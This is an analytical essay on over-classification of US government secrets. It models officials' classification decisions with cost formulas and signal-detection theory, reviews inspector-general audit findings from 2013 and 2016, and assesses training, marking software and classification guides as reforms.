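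He was less even-handed about what adversaries already know. Borrowing from trade secret law, he proposed that officials should presume an adversary lacks a piece of information unless they have adequate proof that it has it. The radar official cannot find out what foreign engineers have worked out, and so would have to assume they have worked out nothing. Since governments rarely announce what they know about each other's weapons, this presumption would raise *p* in a great many cases.

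The presidents' orders have mostly left *C* out of the decision. Carter told senior officials to weigh the public interest in some declassification decisions, but Reagan dropped the test. According to Quist, the government explained that judges in freedom of information cases had begun to second-guess officials about damage. Obama's four conditions for classifying a fact do not mention the benefits of releasing it either. Quist argued that officials weigh the costs anyway and that the order should require them to. He also suggested that, at a minimum, officials should not classify a fact unless the expected damage exceeds the direct cost of guarding it. Guarding a fact always costs something, and in 1993 government auditors found that an ordinary filing cabinet cost $174 while one approved for secrets cost $2,160.

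The formula seems to conflict with the written default, under which an official with significant doubt must not classify. If a one-in-five chance that the document is harmless counts as significant doubt, he may classify only when *p* is above 80 percent. That threshold would make sense only if needless secrecy were four times as bad as a harmful release, which few people would accept for the range of a radar. But the default concerns doubt about "the need to classify", and an official can be sure of the need to guard against a 10 percent chance of losing a pilot. On this reading, the default applies only if he has weighed the risk and still cannot decide. The order's text supports either reading, and an official who takes the first may well conclude that the default is reckless and ignore it.

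So far the official has counted the public's losses. His own may be very different, since officials expect punishment for releasing a secret and almost none for keeping one needlessly. Suppose he would still lose 100 from a harmful release, but only 0.1 from needless secrecy, for the minor nuisance of handling a classified document. His threshold for classifying then falls to about 0.1 percent. If a document has a 1 percent chance of doing harm, the public would prefer its release, because it loses 1 on average from release and about 5 from secrecy. The official classifies it, because he loses 1 on average from release and only about 0.1 from secrecy. With these numbers, he classifies every document whose chance of doing harm is between about 0.1 and 4.8 percent, though the public would prefer to have them released.

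### Skill and caution

An official may classify a harmless document because he cannot tell that it is harmless, or because he suspects it is harmless but classifies it anyway. Psychologists and engineers separate these two causes with signal-detection theory, which they developed to study how people and machines distinguish signals from noise. The numbers in the following example are invented for illustration.

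Suppose an official reads each document and scores how dangerous it looks. Scores for harmless documents follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1). Scores for harmful ones follow N(*d*,1), the same curve moved up by *d*. The larger *d* is, the less the curves overlap and the better the official can tell harmful documents from harmless ones.

He also needs a rule for when to classify. For any score *x*, the likelihood ratio is how many times more often harmful documents get that score than harmless ones. With these curves it equals e raised to the power *dx* − *d*²/2. If the official classifies whenever the ratio exceeds some number *b*, taking logarithms shows that he classifies every document with a score above:

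ln(*b*)/*d* + *d*/2

A low *b* means he is very cautious. At ln(*b*) = −4, he classifies a document even if its score is 50 times more typical of harmless documents. At ln(*b*) = −1, he stops classifying once the score is about three times more typical of harmless documents.

*b* should equal *C*/*H* from the earlier formula, multiplied by the number of harmless documents for every harmful one. If there are seven, the public's losses (*H* = 100, *C* = 5) give an ln(*b*) of about −1. The official's private losses (*H* = 100, *C* = 0.1) give about −5, which is even more cautious than the −4 in the table. The table's last column uses the public's losses and the same mix of documents.

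| Skill and caution | Harmless documents classified | Harmful documents released | Average public loss per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d* = 1, ln(*b*) = −4 | nearly 100% | almost none | 4.4 |
| *d* = 2, ln(*b*) = −4 | 84% | 0.1% | 3.7 |
| *d* = 1, ln(*b*) = −1 | 69% | 7% | 3.9 |
| *d* = 2, ln(*b*) = −1 | 31% | 7% | 2.2 |

Training should raise *d*, because it teaches officials to recognize what is harmful. Very cautious officials still classify 84 percent of harmless documents after *d* doubles. They can now see that many of these are probably harmless, but they need more certainty than that to leave a document unclassified. For less cautious officials, the same increase cuts the share from 69 to 31 percent.

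Rewards and penalties should change *b*. If an agency made its officials less cautious without training them, the share of harmless documents classified would fall by 31 percentage points, from nearly 100 percent to 69 percent. Training alone would reduce the share by 16 points, and training and incentives together would reduce it by 69. So if an agency tries only one of them and sees little improvement, that doesn't mean the one it tried is useless.

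Less cautious officials also release more harmful documents, about one in 15 at ln(*b*) = −1. With the losses assumed here, the public is still better off, but someone who thinks *H* is far above 100 would disagree. The table also shows that a larger reduction in over-classification does not always mean a better result for the public. Officials release more harmless documents under incentives alone than under training alone, but training alone leaves the public slightly better off because they release so few harmful ones.

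Classification guides work differently, by deciding doubtful cases in advance so that the people who use them don't have to. If the guide for the radar says that "several hundred kilometers" is unclassified, the staff officer does not need a score for that phrase. How much this helps depends on who wrote the guide. A cautious author may settle every doubtful case in favor of secrecy, and thousands of people will then follow those decisions without judging the cases themselves.

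Structural reforms change who decides or how long secrecy lasts. An outside panel may have a higher *b* than the agency because its members would be blamed less for a leak, but it may also have a lower *d* because they know less about the subject. An expiry date does not change the share of harmless documents that are classified, but it limits how long each mistake lasts if the secrecy ends on that date.

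The model simplifies the real decision in several ways. In practice, harm comes in degrees, and *H* varies enormously between documents. The model leaves out the mosaic problem because it treats documents separately. Most classifiers are derivative and have to judge whether an earlier decision covers their words, which is a different skill from predicting harm. The reforms also overlap more than they do in the model. A training course that dwells on spies and prosecutions could make officials more cautious, and an official who expects an auditor to check his reasons may read documents more carefully and so raise his own *d*. Measuring *d* or *b* in a real agency would require an independent judgment of which documents are harmful, and experts often disagree about that, as they did about Morland's article.

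## What over-classification is and how much has been found

Senior officials have estimated that half or more of all classified information does not need its marking. Inspectors who read samples of classified documents have usually found over-classification in about a tenth of them or fewer. The gap is partly because the two groups were counting different things, and the government has never settled what "over-classification" means.

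### What counts as over-classification

Obama's order defines classification and declassification but not over-classification. Congress put the word in the title of the Reducing Over-Classification Act without defining it, which Aftergood, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, called "a minor act of legislative malpractice". The inspectors general who had to carry out the Act asked ISOO for a definition. ISOO defined over-classification as classifying information that fails at least one of the standards in section 1.1 of the order, which include the four conditions for original classification.

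A newspaper article fails the test for classification because the government does not own it, and an embassy's dinner menu fails because its release could not damage national security. Officials have classified information of both kinds, according to Aftergood. Goitein and Shapiro describe a Navy report from the Second World War, "Shark Attacks on Human Beings", that stayed classified until 1958, when a House subcommittee asked whether it needed to be. The report described 69 attacks, most of them from before the war, and included a 1916 article from a museum magazine. In 2011, the National Security Agency announced that it had declassified a German study of cryptography from 1809, which anyone could already read on Google Books, according to the Los Angeles Times' *When secrecy gets out of hand* (2011).

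An official may also be right to classify something but set the level too high. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, gives an example in *Managing Sensitive Information* (2006). Its auditors questioned a Defense Department document marked Secret, and the office responsible agreed that it should be Confidential. Inspectors have not been consistent about whether this counts as over-classification. CIGIE's *Summary Report of Inspectors General Efforts* (2019) includes classifying at too high a level in one statement of ISOO's definition but omits it from another.

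Secrecy can also last too long. In 2010, the Defense Department refused to declassify decades-old documents about "Poodle Blanket", a plan for a possible conflict with the Soviet Union over West Berlin. Goitein and Shapiro list this as over-classification. But the official who first classified the plan probably made no mistake, and section 1.1 contains no time limit, so ISOO's definition does not clearly cover the case.

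A marking error may have nothing to do with excessive secrecy. The Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general faulted a paragraph marked "U/FOUO" because the correct label, for unclassified information meant for official use only, is "U//FOUO". The paragraph was unclassified with either label. The Federation of American Scientists' *IG Finds Classification Program at EPA Full of Errors* reports that none of the 19 derivative documents in that review fully met the requirements. This doesn't show that any of them should have been public.

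Aftergood objects mainly that ISOO's definition omits information that officials are allowed to classify but should not. The order says that officials "may" classify information that meets the conditions, not that they must. Even the Justice Department's inspector general got this wrong, describing intelligence sources and methods as information that "shall be classified". Aftergood would call information over-classified if keeping it secret interferes with another important function, such as sharing it with people who need it, or prevents the public from consenting to major national security activities. The CIA's use of waterboarding and the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records were over-classified by his definition but not by ISOO's.

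His definition is closer to what most critics of secrecy complain about, and it takes account of the benefits of disclosure, which the order's conditions leave out. It is also much harder to apply, because an inspector can check whether a fact belongs to one of the eight categories but has no obvious basis for deciding which activities need public consent. ISOO's definition suits inspections better, but inspectors using it could find very little over-classification in an agency whose secrets the public would strongly object to.

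### The estimates

The following table lists the main estimates and how people arrived at them. The percentages for document samples are shares of the documents read.

| Estimate | Method | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seitz task force, 1970 | Panel's judgment about scientific and technical secrets | Could shrink by perhaps 90% | Goitein and Shapiro |
| Rodney McDaniel, National Security Council official under Reagan | Personal estimate | Only 10% of classification legitimately protects secrets | Goitein and Shapiro |
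| Senior Defense Department official, 2004 | Personal estimate, including too high a level | 50% over-classified | GAO |
| Requests for declassification review, as reported in 2011 | Agencies' own decisions on requested records | At least partial release in 92% of cases | Goitein and Shapiro |
| Defense Department offices, 2006 | Outside auditors read 111 documents | Auditors questioned 29 (26%) | GAO |
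| Defense, 2013 | Inspectors read 220 documents | 23 misclassified or over-classified (10%) | CIGIE |
| State, 2013 | Inspectors read 34 documents | 1 over-classified (3%) | CIGIE |
| Agency for International Development, 2013 | Inspectors read 21 documents | None over-classified | CIGIE |
| Energy, 2016 | Inspectors read 232 documents and e-mails | 17 with major errors (7%) | CIGIE |
| Transportation, 2016 | Inspectors sampled 70 documents | About 7.5% over-classified in one component, 3.5% in another | CIGIE |

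The officials' estimates deserve some weight because they had worked with classified material and all thought the problem was large. But their figures were impressions in round numbers, and a few absurd secrets are easier to remember than thousands of ordinary ones. They were also not all estimating the same thing. The Defense official included information that belonged at a lower classification level, so she was not claiming that half of all classified information should be public. The Seitz task force, a panel of the Defense Science Board, thought the government could "profitably" reduce the volume of scientific secrets. This is a judgment about whether the benefits of secrecy outweighed the harms, which is closer to Aftergood's definition than to ISOO's.

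The figure of 92 percent comes from actual decisions, but it counts a case as a success if the agency releases any part of the records, so it doesn't measure how much of the text was releasable. If each document had ten paragraphs, and each paragraph independently had a 22 percent chance of being releasable, the probability that a document had at least one releasable paragraph would be 1 − 0.78¹⁰, or about 92 percent. Paragraphs in the same document tend to be alike, so the true share of releasable text would have to be higher than 22 percent to produce this result, but it could still be far below 92 percent.

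Requesters also choose what to ask for, and they have little reason to spend years pursuing the design of a current weapon. Their requests therefore probably contain a larger share of releasable documents than a random sample of the government's secrets would.

Many requested records are also old. A decision to release one shows that it no longer needs protection, but the official who classified it may have been right at the time. Senator John Kerry also judged documents by their current sensitivity in 1993, after leading an investigation into missing American service members. He said that of the thousands of documents he had looked at, no more than a couple of hundred pages had any "current classification importance". An inspector who reads last year's documents is mostly judging whether officials were right to classify them, because the secrets have had little time to become harmless.

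These differences explain why the request figure is much higher than the inspectors' figures, but not why officials thought half or more of the secrets in use were unjustified.

### What the inspections measured

The Act required the inspectors general to coordinate so that their results would be comparable across agencies. A working group wrote a common guide, and ISOO supplied tools for checking agency regulations, interviewing officials and judging individual classification decisions. Over the two rounds, in 2013 and 2016, thirteen inspectors general read 3,797 documents and e-mails. They also interviewed or surveyed 542 derivative classifiers in the first round and 2,200 in the second.

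Looking for over-classification was a small part of the Department of Defense Inspector General's *DoD Evaluation of Over-Classification of National Security Information* (2013). The evaluation covered eight areas, including training, self-inspections and statistical reports, but over-classification was not one of them. The staff read 1,260 classified documents in all. The 10 percent figure comes from a review of 220 documents, which mainly checked whether markings were consistent and cited the right authority. That figure also includes documents that were "misclassified" in some other way, so the over-classified share may have been smaller.

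The day after the report's release, Aftergood argued in the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* that the inspector general had examined how officials classify information, but not what they classify or why. He thought the marking errors in 70 percent of the documents were "beside the point", and objected that the inspector general had ignored an expert board's finding that over-classification was compromising the whole system. Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden had both said they leaked documents partly because they thought the government was wrong to keep them secret, but the inspector general had not asked whether they were right about any of the documents. Aftergood wanted the department to withdraw the report and start again.

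Withdrawing the review would have been excessive, since the marking errors it found were real and the Act had asked whether officials followed the rules. But Aftergood was right that the review could not show how much needless secrecy there was. The inspector general wrote that the over-classification it had found had not "prevented or delayed the release of information not requiring protection". This is hard to reconcile with ISOO's definition, because information that fails the standard does not require protection, and marking it secret at least delays its release. The inspector general may have meant only that nobody had done this on purpose.

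Derivative classification makes over-classification harder to count. If a guide lists a harmless fact as Secret, an inspector who compares documents with the guide will pass every document that repeats the fact. The original mistake may affect thousands of documents, none of which are counted as over-classified. When inspectors do find over-classification, it is often because somebody departed from the source. At the State Department, the one over-classified document in the sample was a telegram whose writer had copied the marking from an earlier telegram without including any of its classified content.

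GAO's auditors came closer to judging the substance. They read 111 recent documents from five offices under the Secretary of Defense and questioned 29, most often because they doubted that all the marked information met the criteria or because similar information in the same document was marked differently. Three offices replied about 17 of the documents, including 13 in which the auditors had questioned the need for some of the secrecy. The offices conceded that the information in five of these was unclassified and that a sixth should go down from Secret to Confidential, and they gave no opinion on three. The other two offices never answered, which left 12 documents unresolved.

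The auditors did not draw a random sample, so their results cannot be generalized to the whole department. But the offices conceded nearly half of the 13 cases when asked to justify the secrecy. Inspectors would probably have found more over-classification if they had asked agencies to justify the secrecy of every document in their samples, though many agencies would have defended their decisions.

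An agency's explanation can also settle a doubtful case in its favor. The Environmental Protection Agency had classified data in a scientific report, although the report recorded doubts about whether releasing some of the data would threaten national security. The inspector general thought this looked like over-classification and cited the order's clause on doubt. The agency's security office then explained the threat, and the inspector general accepted the explanation. The explanation may well have been correct, but the doubt did not lead to disclosure even in this rare case where it was on record.

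The samples were also small. Even if one in eight classified documents at the Agency for International Development had been over-classified, a random sample of 21 would contain none about 6 percent of the time. The Energy Department's 17 documents give a better estimate because they come from a sample of 232. But the inspector general counted wrong declassification instructions among the major errors, so some of the 17 may not have involved needless secrecy.

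### Whether over-classification fell between 2013 and 2016

Five of the 13 inspectors general found over-classification in 2013, and three did in 2016. CIGIE's breakdown by agency does not support reading this drop as progress.

| Department or agency | 2013 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Found | Not addressed |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Found | Not addressed |
| State | Found | Not addressed |
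| Energy | Found | Found |
| Justice | Found | Found |
| Transportation | Not addressed | Found |
| Agriculture | Not found | Not found |
| Agency for International Development | Not found | Not addressed |
| Five others | Not addressed | Not addressed |

Five of the seven inspectors general who addressed over-classification in 2013 found it, as did three of the four who addressed it in 2016. Only those at Energy, Justice and Agriculture addressed it in both years, and none of their findings changed. Two of the three found over-classification both times. The other three inspectors general who found it in 2013 did not address it in 2016, while Transportation's found it in 2016 after not addressing it in 2013.

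Some of these findings are weaker than the table suggests. The table includes the Environmental Protection Agency because of data that the agency successfully defended keeping secret, and Justice's 2016 finding was only that one component's practices might lead to classifying too much or too little. The second round of inspections mainly checked whether agencies had carried out the recommendations from the first, which is how the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Follow up to DoD Evaluation of Over-Classification of National Security Information* (2016) describes its purpose. Marking errors fell at some agencies, but these inspections don't show whether over-classification rose or fell.

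The inspectors' percentages are therefore best read as rough minimums for the agencies they examined. Even a low rate would matter because the government classifies so much. If one in 20 of the 49 million derivative classification decisions reported for fiscal 2017 was needless, the total would be nearly 2.5 million.

### Whether officials agree about the same document

Measuring the share of documents that are over-classified requires knowing the correct classification of each one. Aftergood wrote for the Federation of American Scientists in 2008 that many good-faith disputes about classification have an "irreducible subjective element". If trained officials often disagree about the same document, any measured error rate will depend partly on who measures it.

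Officials sometimes disagree about what should be secret. In 2004, the Defense Intelligence Agency blacked out parts of a biographical sketch of the Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet, although the Clinton administration had already declassified the document. The hidden passages said that he drank scotch and pisco sours and liked parties. *America classifies way too much information and we are all less safe* (Blanton, 2015) gives an example about the Cuban missile crisis. In 2013, the Defense Department withheld references to Turkey from an account of Nikita Khrushchev's offer to trade Soviet missiles in Cuba for American ones in Turkey, although Khrushchev had made the offer in a public message in 1962.

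Newer documents are also classified inconsistently. In the Defense inspector general's survey of 129 derivative classifiers for the 2013 review, 60 percent had seen similar information classified at different levels in different documents. A later inspection found that inaccurate or incomplete classification guides could still cause such inconsistency across programs, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon's classification system lacks consistency, IG finds* (2022). These reports show that officials disagree, but they don't measure how often officials would disagree about the same set of documents.

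Souza, Coelho and colleagues (2016), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets*, wrote that they had yet to see a controlled experiment on this question. They approached it indirectly, by testing whether software could predict how diplomats had marked their cables. If diplomats had chosen markings almost at random, there would have been no pattern for the software to learn. The researchers used 981,083 State Department cables from the 1970s that the government had since released in full. They trained the software on the words of each cable and other details available before it was sent, such as the subject and the embassies involved, and tested it on cables left out of its training.

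The software identified 90 percent of the classified cables. The researchers report fewer than 11 percent false positives, by which they mean the share of flagged cables that were unclassified. The software wrongly flagged 19 percent of all the unclassified cables.

The result also depended on a vague label called Limited Official Use, which diplomats put on sensitive cables that were not Confidential or Secret. The researchers got the 90 percent figure by treating these cables as classified. When they grouped the Limited Official Use cables with the unclassified ones, the software found only 78 percent of the Confidential and Secret cables. When they excluded them, it found 92 percent. So diplomats' markings were fairly predictable in clear cases and much less predictable in borderline ones. The software also found only 62 percent of Secret cables when it had to separate them from all others,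 including Confidential ones.

Predictable markings can still be wrong. If every embassy had needlessly marked its cables about troop levels Secret, the software would have learned to predict that marking, and the researchers would have scored its predictions as correct. They did look at cables where the software and the diplomats disagreed, and reported many examples of both over-classification and under-classification. Hundreds of cables had been recorded as unclassified by mistake, since the text showed that the writer had marked them Confidential. Others had been sent unclassified even though experts with clearances thought they would have been highly sensitive, such as one with a confidential informant's account of the kidnapping of the Cypriot president's son. One apparent case of over-classification was a Secret cable that only confirmed a hotel booking in Egypt for two men, though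 the text would not show whether they were on a sensitive mission.

The most sensitive cables are also underrepresented. The researchers could not use any that the government still withheld, and the collection contained nothing marked Top Secret. The database lacked the text of about 120,000 others, and Secret cables were more than three times as likely to be missing text as those marked Unclassified or Limited Official Use. The most sensitive cables might have been easier or harder to predict than the rest.

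Hillary Clinton's e-mails from her time as secretary of state provided an accidental test of how well people, rather than software, identify classified information. Reviewers later decided that 6.9 percent of the e-mails they examined contained classified information, although she and her aides had treated them as unclassified. Souza and colleagues point out that this figure covers only mistakes of under-classification. Nobody reviewed the messages the same people had sent on secure systems to see how many did not belong there. Nor did anyone measure how often other State Department officials made the same mistake, and the reviewers' judgment was not necessarily better than that of Clinton's aides.

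The researchers called for double-blind tests, in which officials would judge the same documents without knowing the original marking or each other's answers. The scoring would need to correct for chance agreement, because two officials who each classify 90 percent of documents at random will agree on 82 percent of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A standard correction, Cohen's kappa, subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides the result by the largest value it could have had. If the two officials agreed on 91 percent of the documents, kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5, which is halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

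Two officials who both classify whenever they are in doubt could also score highly while keeping the same harmless documents secret. To detect this, the test would have to include some documents whose effects are known, such as ones that leaked years ago.

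## Training, marking software and classification guides

Agencies have mainly tried to reduce over-classification by training officials, installing software that supplies the markings, and writing guides that settle questions in advance. These reforms are designed for officials who err because they don't know the right answer, as many do. But some officials classify in doubtful cases because they fear being blamed for a leak. Knowing the rules better gives them little reason to stop, which is why training alone did so little in the signal-detection example.

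### Training

Obama's order requires original classification authorities to take training every year and derivative classifiers at least every two years. The courses must emphasize avoiding over-classification and cover topics including how to mark documents, how long secrecy should last and how to challenge a decision. Agencies have to suspend the authority of anyone who misses the training. None of the 13 inspectors general whose work CIGIE summarized reported that an agency had done so.

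In 2013, nine of the 13 inspectors general had concerns about how their agencies trained derivative classifiers. In 2016, only three did. The drop looks much less like progress in CIGIE's breakdown by agency. Of the original nine, five did not address the subject again, two (Treasury and Agriculture) were still concerned, and only two (Defense and Justice) reported improvement. The third inspector general with concerns in 2016 was Homeland Security's, who had been satisfied in 2013. The department had since introduced new marking software, and only 9 of the 102 users interviewed said they had been trained to use it.

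The Defense Department's improvement consisted of offering more training. Several people interviewed in 2013 had never heard of the department's security training center. The department's Inspector General had recommended publicizing the center and making sure that classifiers received up-to-date training. By December 2016, the department had fully carried out these two recommendations and only part of each of the other eleven. The center was offering more courses in more formats, but nobody had tested whether they changed how people classified information.

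Some officials needed the training. Justice Department officials told their inspector general that they knew certain source documents were wrongly marked but did not know what to do about it. The State Department employee who wrote the over-classified telegram had not taken the mandatory course.

But if the agencies' own figures are right, lack of training cannot explain most of the errors. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General, most parts of the department reported around 2013 that 90 to 100 percent of their derivative classifiers had received training. The Inspector General still found errors in 70 percent of the documents sampled. The training figures may have been too high. The Treasury, for example, told ISOO that all its original classification authorities had completed training in fiscal 2014, but it had no training records for nine of the 13.

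### Errors in 2013 and 2016

The inspectors general also read samples of documents in both rounds, so error rates can be compared before and after agencies improved their training. The following figures from CIGIE are shares of documents with errors, except at Homeland Security, where the inspectors counted individual errors rather than documents.

| Department | 2013 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense, documents | 70% | 63% |
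| Defense, e-mails | 100% | 85% |
| Transportation | 72% | 67% |
| Energy | 65% | 66% with marking errors, 7% with more serious ones |
| Health and Human Services | 10% | 28% |
| Homeland Security | 59 errors in 372 documents | 48 errors in 269 documents |
| Treasury | No figure | 90% |

Most of these are marking errors. At the Treasury, for example, 97 of 108 classification decisions had at least one error, such as a missing paragraph marking or an incomplete block of text naming the classifier. At Health and Human Services, the entire 28 percent came from documents that didn't give the classifier's position. A department could correct all of these errors without making any more information public.

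Some marking errors do lead to over-classification later. Writers have to mark each paragraph separately so that readers can see which ones are unclassified. If the radar officer's briefing lacks those markings, a colleague who wants to quote only the antenna's dimensions can't tell that they are public and will probably mark them Secret. The Transportation Department's inspector general described a similar risk with paragraphs that combine Confidential and Secret facts. The rules require the writer to mark the whole paragraph Secret, and somebody who later copies only the Confidential fact may mark it Secret too. Reducing marking errors could therefore reduce over-classification somewhat, but the inspections didn't measure by how much.

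The two rounds of reviews also had no control groups. Between them, the Defense Department revised its policies, expanded its training and installed more marking software, and the inspector general credited all of these with the improvement. Time alone could have helped too. In 2013, 52 percent of the Defense documents had problems in the block that identifies the classifier, partly because Obama's order had added a line there, and some documents still cited the order it replaced. Classifiers would probably have made fewer of these mistakes after three more years under the new rules, even without training. An agency could have separated these effects by training some offices a year before others and comparing their documents.

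Several of the changes are small enough to be due to chance. Transportation's inspectors read 70 documents in 2016, and a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about plus or minus 11 percentage points, more than twice the improvement they reported. Defense's inspectors read 220 documents in 2013. If they read about as many in 2016, chance alone would produce a difference of seven points or more about one time in eight. The improvement in Defense e-mails is harder to attribute to chance. At Homeland Security, errors rose slightly, from about 16 per 100 documents to about 18, and the inspector general reasonably described the two rates as similar.

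Error rates also depend on how strictly reviewers look for errors. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) publishes its own rates in its *Fundamental Classification Guidance Review for Fiscal Year 2022* (2022). They were 66 percent in 2017, 56 percent in 2018, 90 percent in both 2019 and 2020, and 85 percent in 2021. ODNI attributes the jump in 2019 to stricter reviews by more expert staff, so the higher rates may not mean that its training course, which it updates every year to address the most common mistakes, has failed. If better reviewers can add 34 points to an error rate, a change of five or seven points at another agency may be due more to the inspectors than to the classifiers.

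### Errors that officials could have avoided

Some of the explanations inspectors general recorded have little to do with ignorance. The Treasury's inspector general thought employees might have left e-mails incompletely marked because they did not take the time, did not believe the markings were important, or replied to or forwarded a message without realizing that this was a classification decision. Training can correct the last problem and perhaps persuade employees that markings matter, but it does not give them more time. Transportation Department employees said they had not marked their briefings properly because they did not intend to send them outside the agency.

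Training seems to work best when officials have misunderstood a rule and have no reason to resist the correction. The Justice Department's security office partly credited better training with ending the reporting of derivative decisions as original ones. Officials lose nothing by calling a decision derivative, and they do not have to release anything.

Defense classifiers sometimes found the same information marked at different levels in different documents. Most of those who did used the higher level in their own documents, which the inspector general called a "better-safe-than-sorry approach". They could have challenged the higher marking instead, but in 2013 most of the classifiers interviewed had not been trained to do that. By 2016, 1,644 of the 1,988 classifiers surveyed in the Navy and Air Force (83 percent) knew that department policy encouraged challenges, but only 135 (about 7 percent)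 had ever questioned a marking, even informally. Some of the others may never have seen a marking worth challenging, although 60 percent of the classifiers in the earlier survey had seen similar information marked inconsistently. Many officials probably knew that they could object and decided not to.

### Marking software and its defaults

Many classification marking tools come with a preset marking that stays on the message unless the writer changes it. That preset becomes the default in practice, even if the people who installed the software never considered the president's rule about doubt.

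In 2013, the Energy Department's inspector general found a classified e-mail system that automatically marked every message Secret//Restricted Data. This was the highest marking the system was allowed to handle, so no message could be marked too low. But even a message booking a meeting room would have been marked as a nuclear secret, and Restricted Data is exempt from the usual expiry dates for classification.

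Every e-mail the Defense Department's inspectors read in 2013 contained an error in marking or classification. The inspector general attributed much of the misclassification in routine messages to preset markings, which users could accept without thinking about what they had written. One template was automatically marked SECRET although its entire content was "nothing significant to report."

A preset marking can create a lot of needless secrecy even if users often correct it. Suppose that 20 percent of the messages on a secure system contain secrets, the preset is Secret, and users change it half the time when it is wrong. Then 40 percent of all messages will carry a Secret marking they do not need. These numbers are invented, but the result does not depend on users fearing leaks or misunderstanding the rules.

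The Defense Department planned to require marking tools on all its classified systems, remove the presets and make users choose a marking. This should help inattentive users, but it does less for cautious or hurried ones, who can still quickly choose Secret. Progress was slow. In 2016, only 46 of 106 security managers surveyed said their organizations had marking tools for e-mail. The e-mail error rate had fallen to 85 percent by then, but CIGIE gives no separate figure for tools without a preset.

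Making Unclassified the default would bring the software closer to the president's rule, but inattentive users would then sometimes send secrets with no warning on them. On a secure network, the first readers would all have clearances, so the main danger would be that one of them copied the text to an ordinary computer. That risk may be worth taking in an office that mostly sends routine messages, but probably not in one that handles the names of informants.

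Software can also introduce errors. The State Department's tool did not let classifiers enter their names and positions, which Obama's order requires. A later version let derivative classifiers mark information as if they had original authority. In 2013, Homeland Security was still using tools that had not been updated for the order. At the Justice Department, users struggled with a new tool in 2015, partly because they did not know enough about marking to answer its questions. The inspector general still thought the tool had improved the department's program and made people more aware of the rules.

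Even a well-designed tool can check only whether the markings are consistent. It can warn a writer who has put a Secret paragraph in a document headed Confidential, but it cannot determine whether the paragraph needs to be Secret. A writer who marks every paragraph Secret will pass the check. Better software could therefore eliminate most marking errors without reducing over-classification.

### Vague guides and unread ones

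A classification guide can settle more than a marking tool can, but only if its entries are precise. The radar guide listed the maximum detection range as Secret until 2036. If the entry had instead read "radar performance, Unclassified to Secret," the officer preparing the slide about half an hour's warning would have had to judge for himself how much damage the slide could do, although he knew less than the authority who wrote the entry. If he was unsure, it would have been safer for him to choose Secret.

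Real guides contain entries like this. The Agriculture Department's guide let people keep information secret for anywhere from 5 to 25 years instead of giving a date. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Development and Maintenance of Department of Defense Security Classification Guides* (2022) describes an Army guide for small satellites that gave no classification level for operational information and technical data in 35 places. The guide for the National Cyber Range, a Defense Department testing facility, listed test results at every level from Unclassified to Top Secret. Some tests are no doubt more sensitive than others, but a guide helps only if readers can tell which level applies to a given result.

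Officials also have to read the guides. At Homeland Security, 15 of the 75 people interviewed in 2013 had never used or even seen a classification guide. The inspector general examined eight of the department's guides and found that all met the requirements, so bad guides were not the reason. In the same round of reviews, the Justice Department's inspector general found that classifiers did not use guides when making derivative decisions. They could copy the marking from an earlier document, which is quicker than looking up the fact but repeats any mistake in that document.

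Five inspectors general examined a combined 472 guides in the two rounds. In four of the five agencies, most of the guides lacked required elements, including correct declassification dates and instructions for challenging a classification, with the name of a contact. The missing contact matters most in doubtful cases, because an officer who cannot decide whether an entry covers his slide can call the person responsible for the guide only if the guide lists that person's name.

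### The reviews of 1995 and 2012

If a classification guide makes too much secret, helping people use it better will not release anything. Somebody also has to reconsider its entries, as the Energy Department did in its topic-by-topic review of 1995. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reducing Government Secrecy* (2009) reports that the department eliminated dozens of obsolete categories as a result, and presents the review as one of the few reforms that measurably reduced secrecy. Aftergood elsewhere reported hundreds of categories, perhaps because he was counting narrower topics.

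Neither number shows how many documents became public, since a category can cover a single measurement or a whole archive. But after the department declassified the history of plutonium production, officials could no longer use that category to withhold a document, whichever office had written it. The Federation thinks the review succeeded because it was detailed and took advice from the public, and wanted other agencies to repeat it. Other agencies might have found less to release, because the Cold War had recently ended and the Energy Department had decades of nuclear history that no longer needed protection.

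Obama's order required every agency with a significant classification program to review its guides by mid-2012 and then every five years. The National Archives' *Information Security Oversight Office Releases Report on Classification Guidance Reviews* (2012) reported that 25 agencies had reviewed 3,103 guides and canceled or merged 869 of them, or 28 percent. The Defense Department alone went from 2,070 guides to 1,657.

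Canceling a guide often releases no information. Some of the canceled guides covered programs that had already ended, and agencies had merged others into guides that kept the same facts secret. Under the Defense Department's rules, officials should cancel a guide once they have declassified everything in it or moved its secrets into a new one, so the cancellation only records a decision they have already made.

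ISOO's director, John Fitzpatrick, had sought a more useful measure by asking agencies to estimate how much classified information their reviews had released and how much they would avoid classifying in future. The Defense Department did not provide these estimates, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Fundamental Classification Review Yields Uncertain Results*. Three of its components said they had declassified nothing because all their secrets were properly classified. These were the Joint Staff and two agencies, one working on advanced research and the other on weapons of mass destruction. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs spy satellites, declassified two facts: that a particular contractor built its satellites, and that it controlled them by radio in real time.

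Small changes like these can still matter. In 2008, the office declassified the fact that it used radar satellites, which led four years later to the release of a large collection of records about QUILL, a radar satellite that flew in 1964. The Energy Department's part of the 2012 review may also have led to the release of a good deal of information over time, because it reduced the number of subjects exempt from automatic declassification and replaced unpredictable declassification events with fixed dates. Judging by the evidence from Defense, however, the count of 869 guides is almost useless as a measure of how much secrecy ended.

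The Federation was more hopeful about the guides that remained. Original classification decisions had fallen by 43 percent between 2010 and 2011, to the lowest number since 1996, and ISOO credited agencies with making better use of guides. But this number can fall without any reduction in secrecy, because classifying a fact already in a guide counts as a derivative decision rather than an original one.

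Some of the improvements announced in 2012 were also less complete than they sounded. The National Archives listed the Environmental Protection Agency's first classification guide among the highlights, but the EPA's inspector general found in 2013 that the agency had no approved guide. In 2016 the EPA still expected to finish one later that year. The guide listed in 2012 was presumably a draft that nobody had approved.

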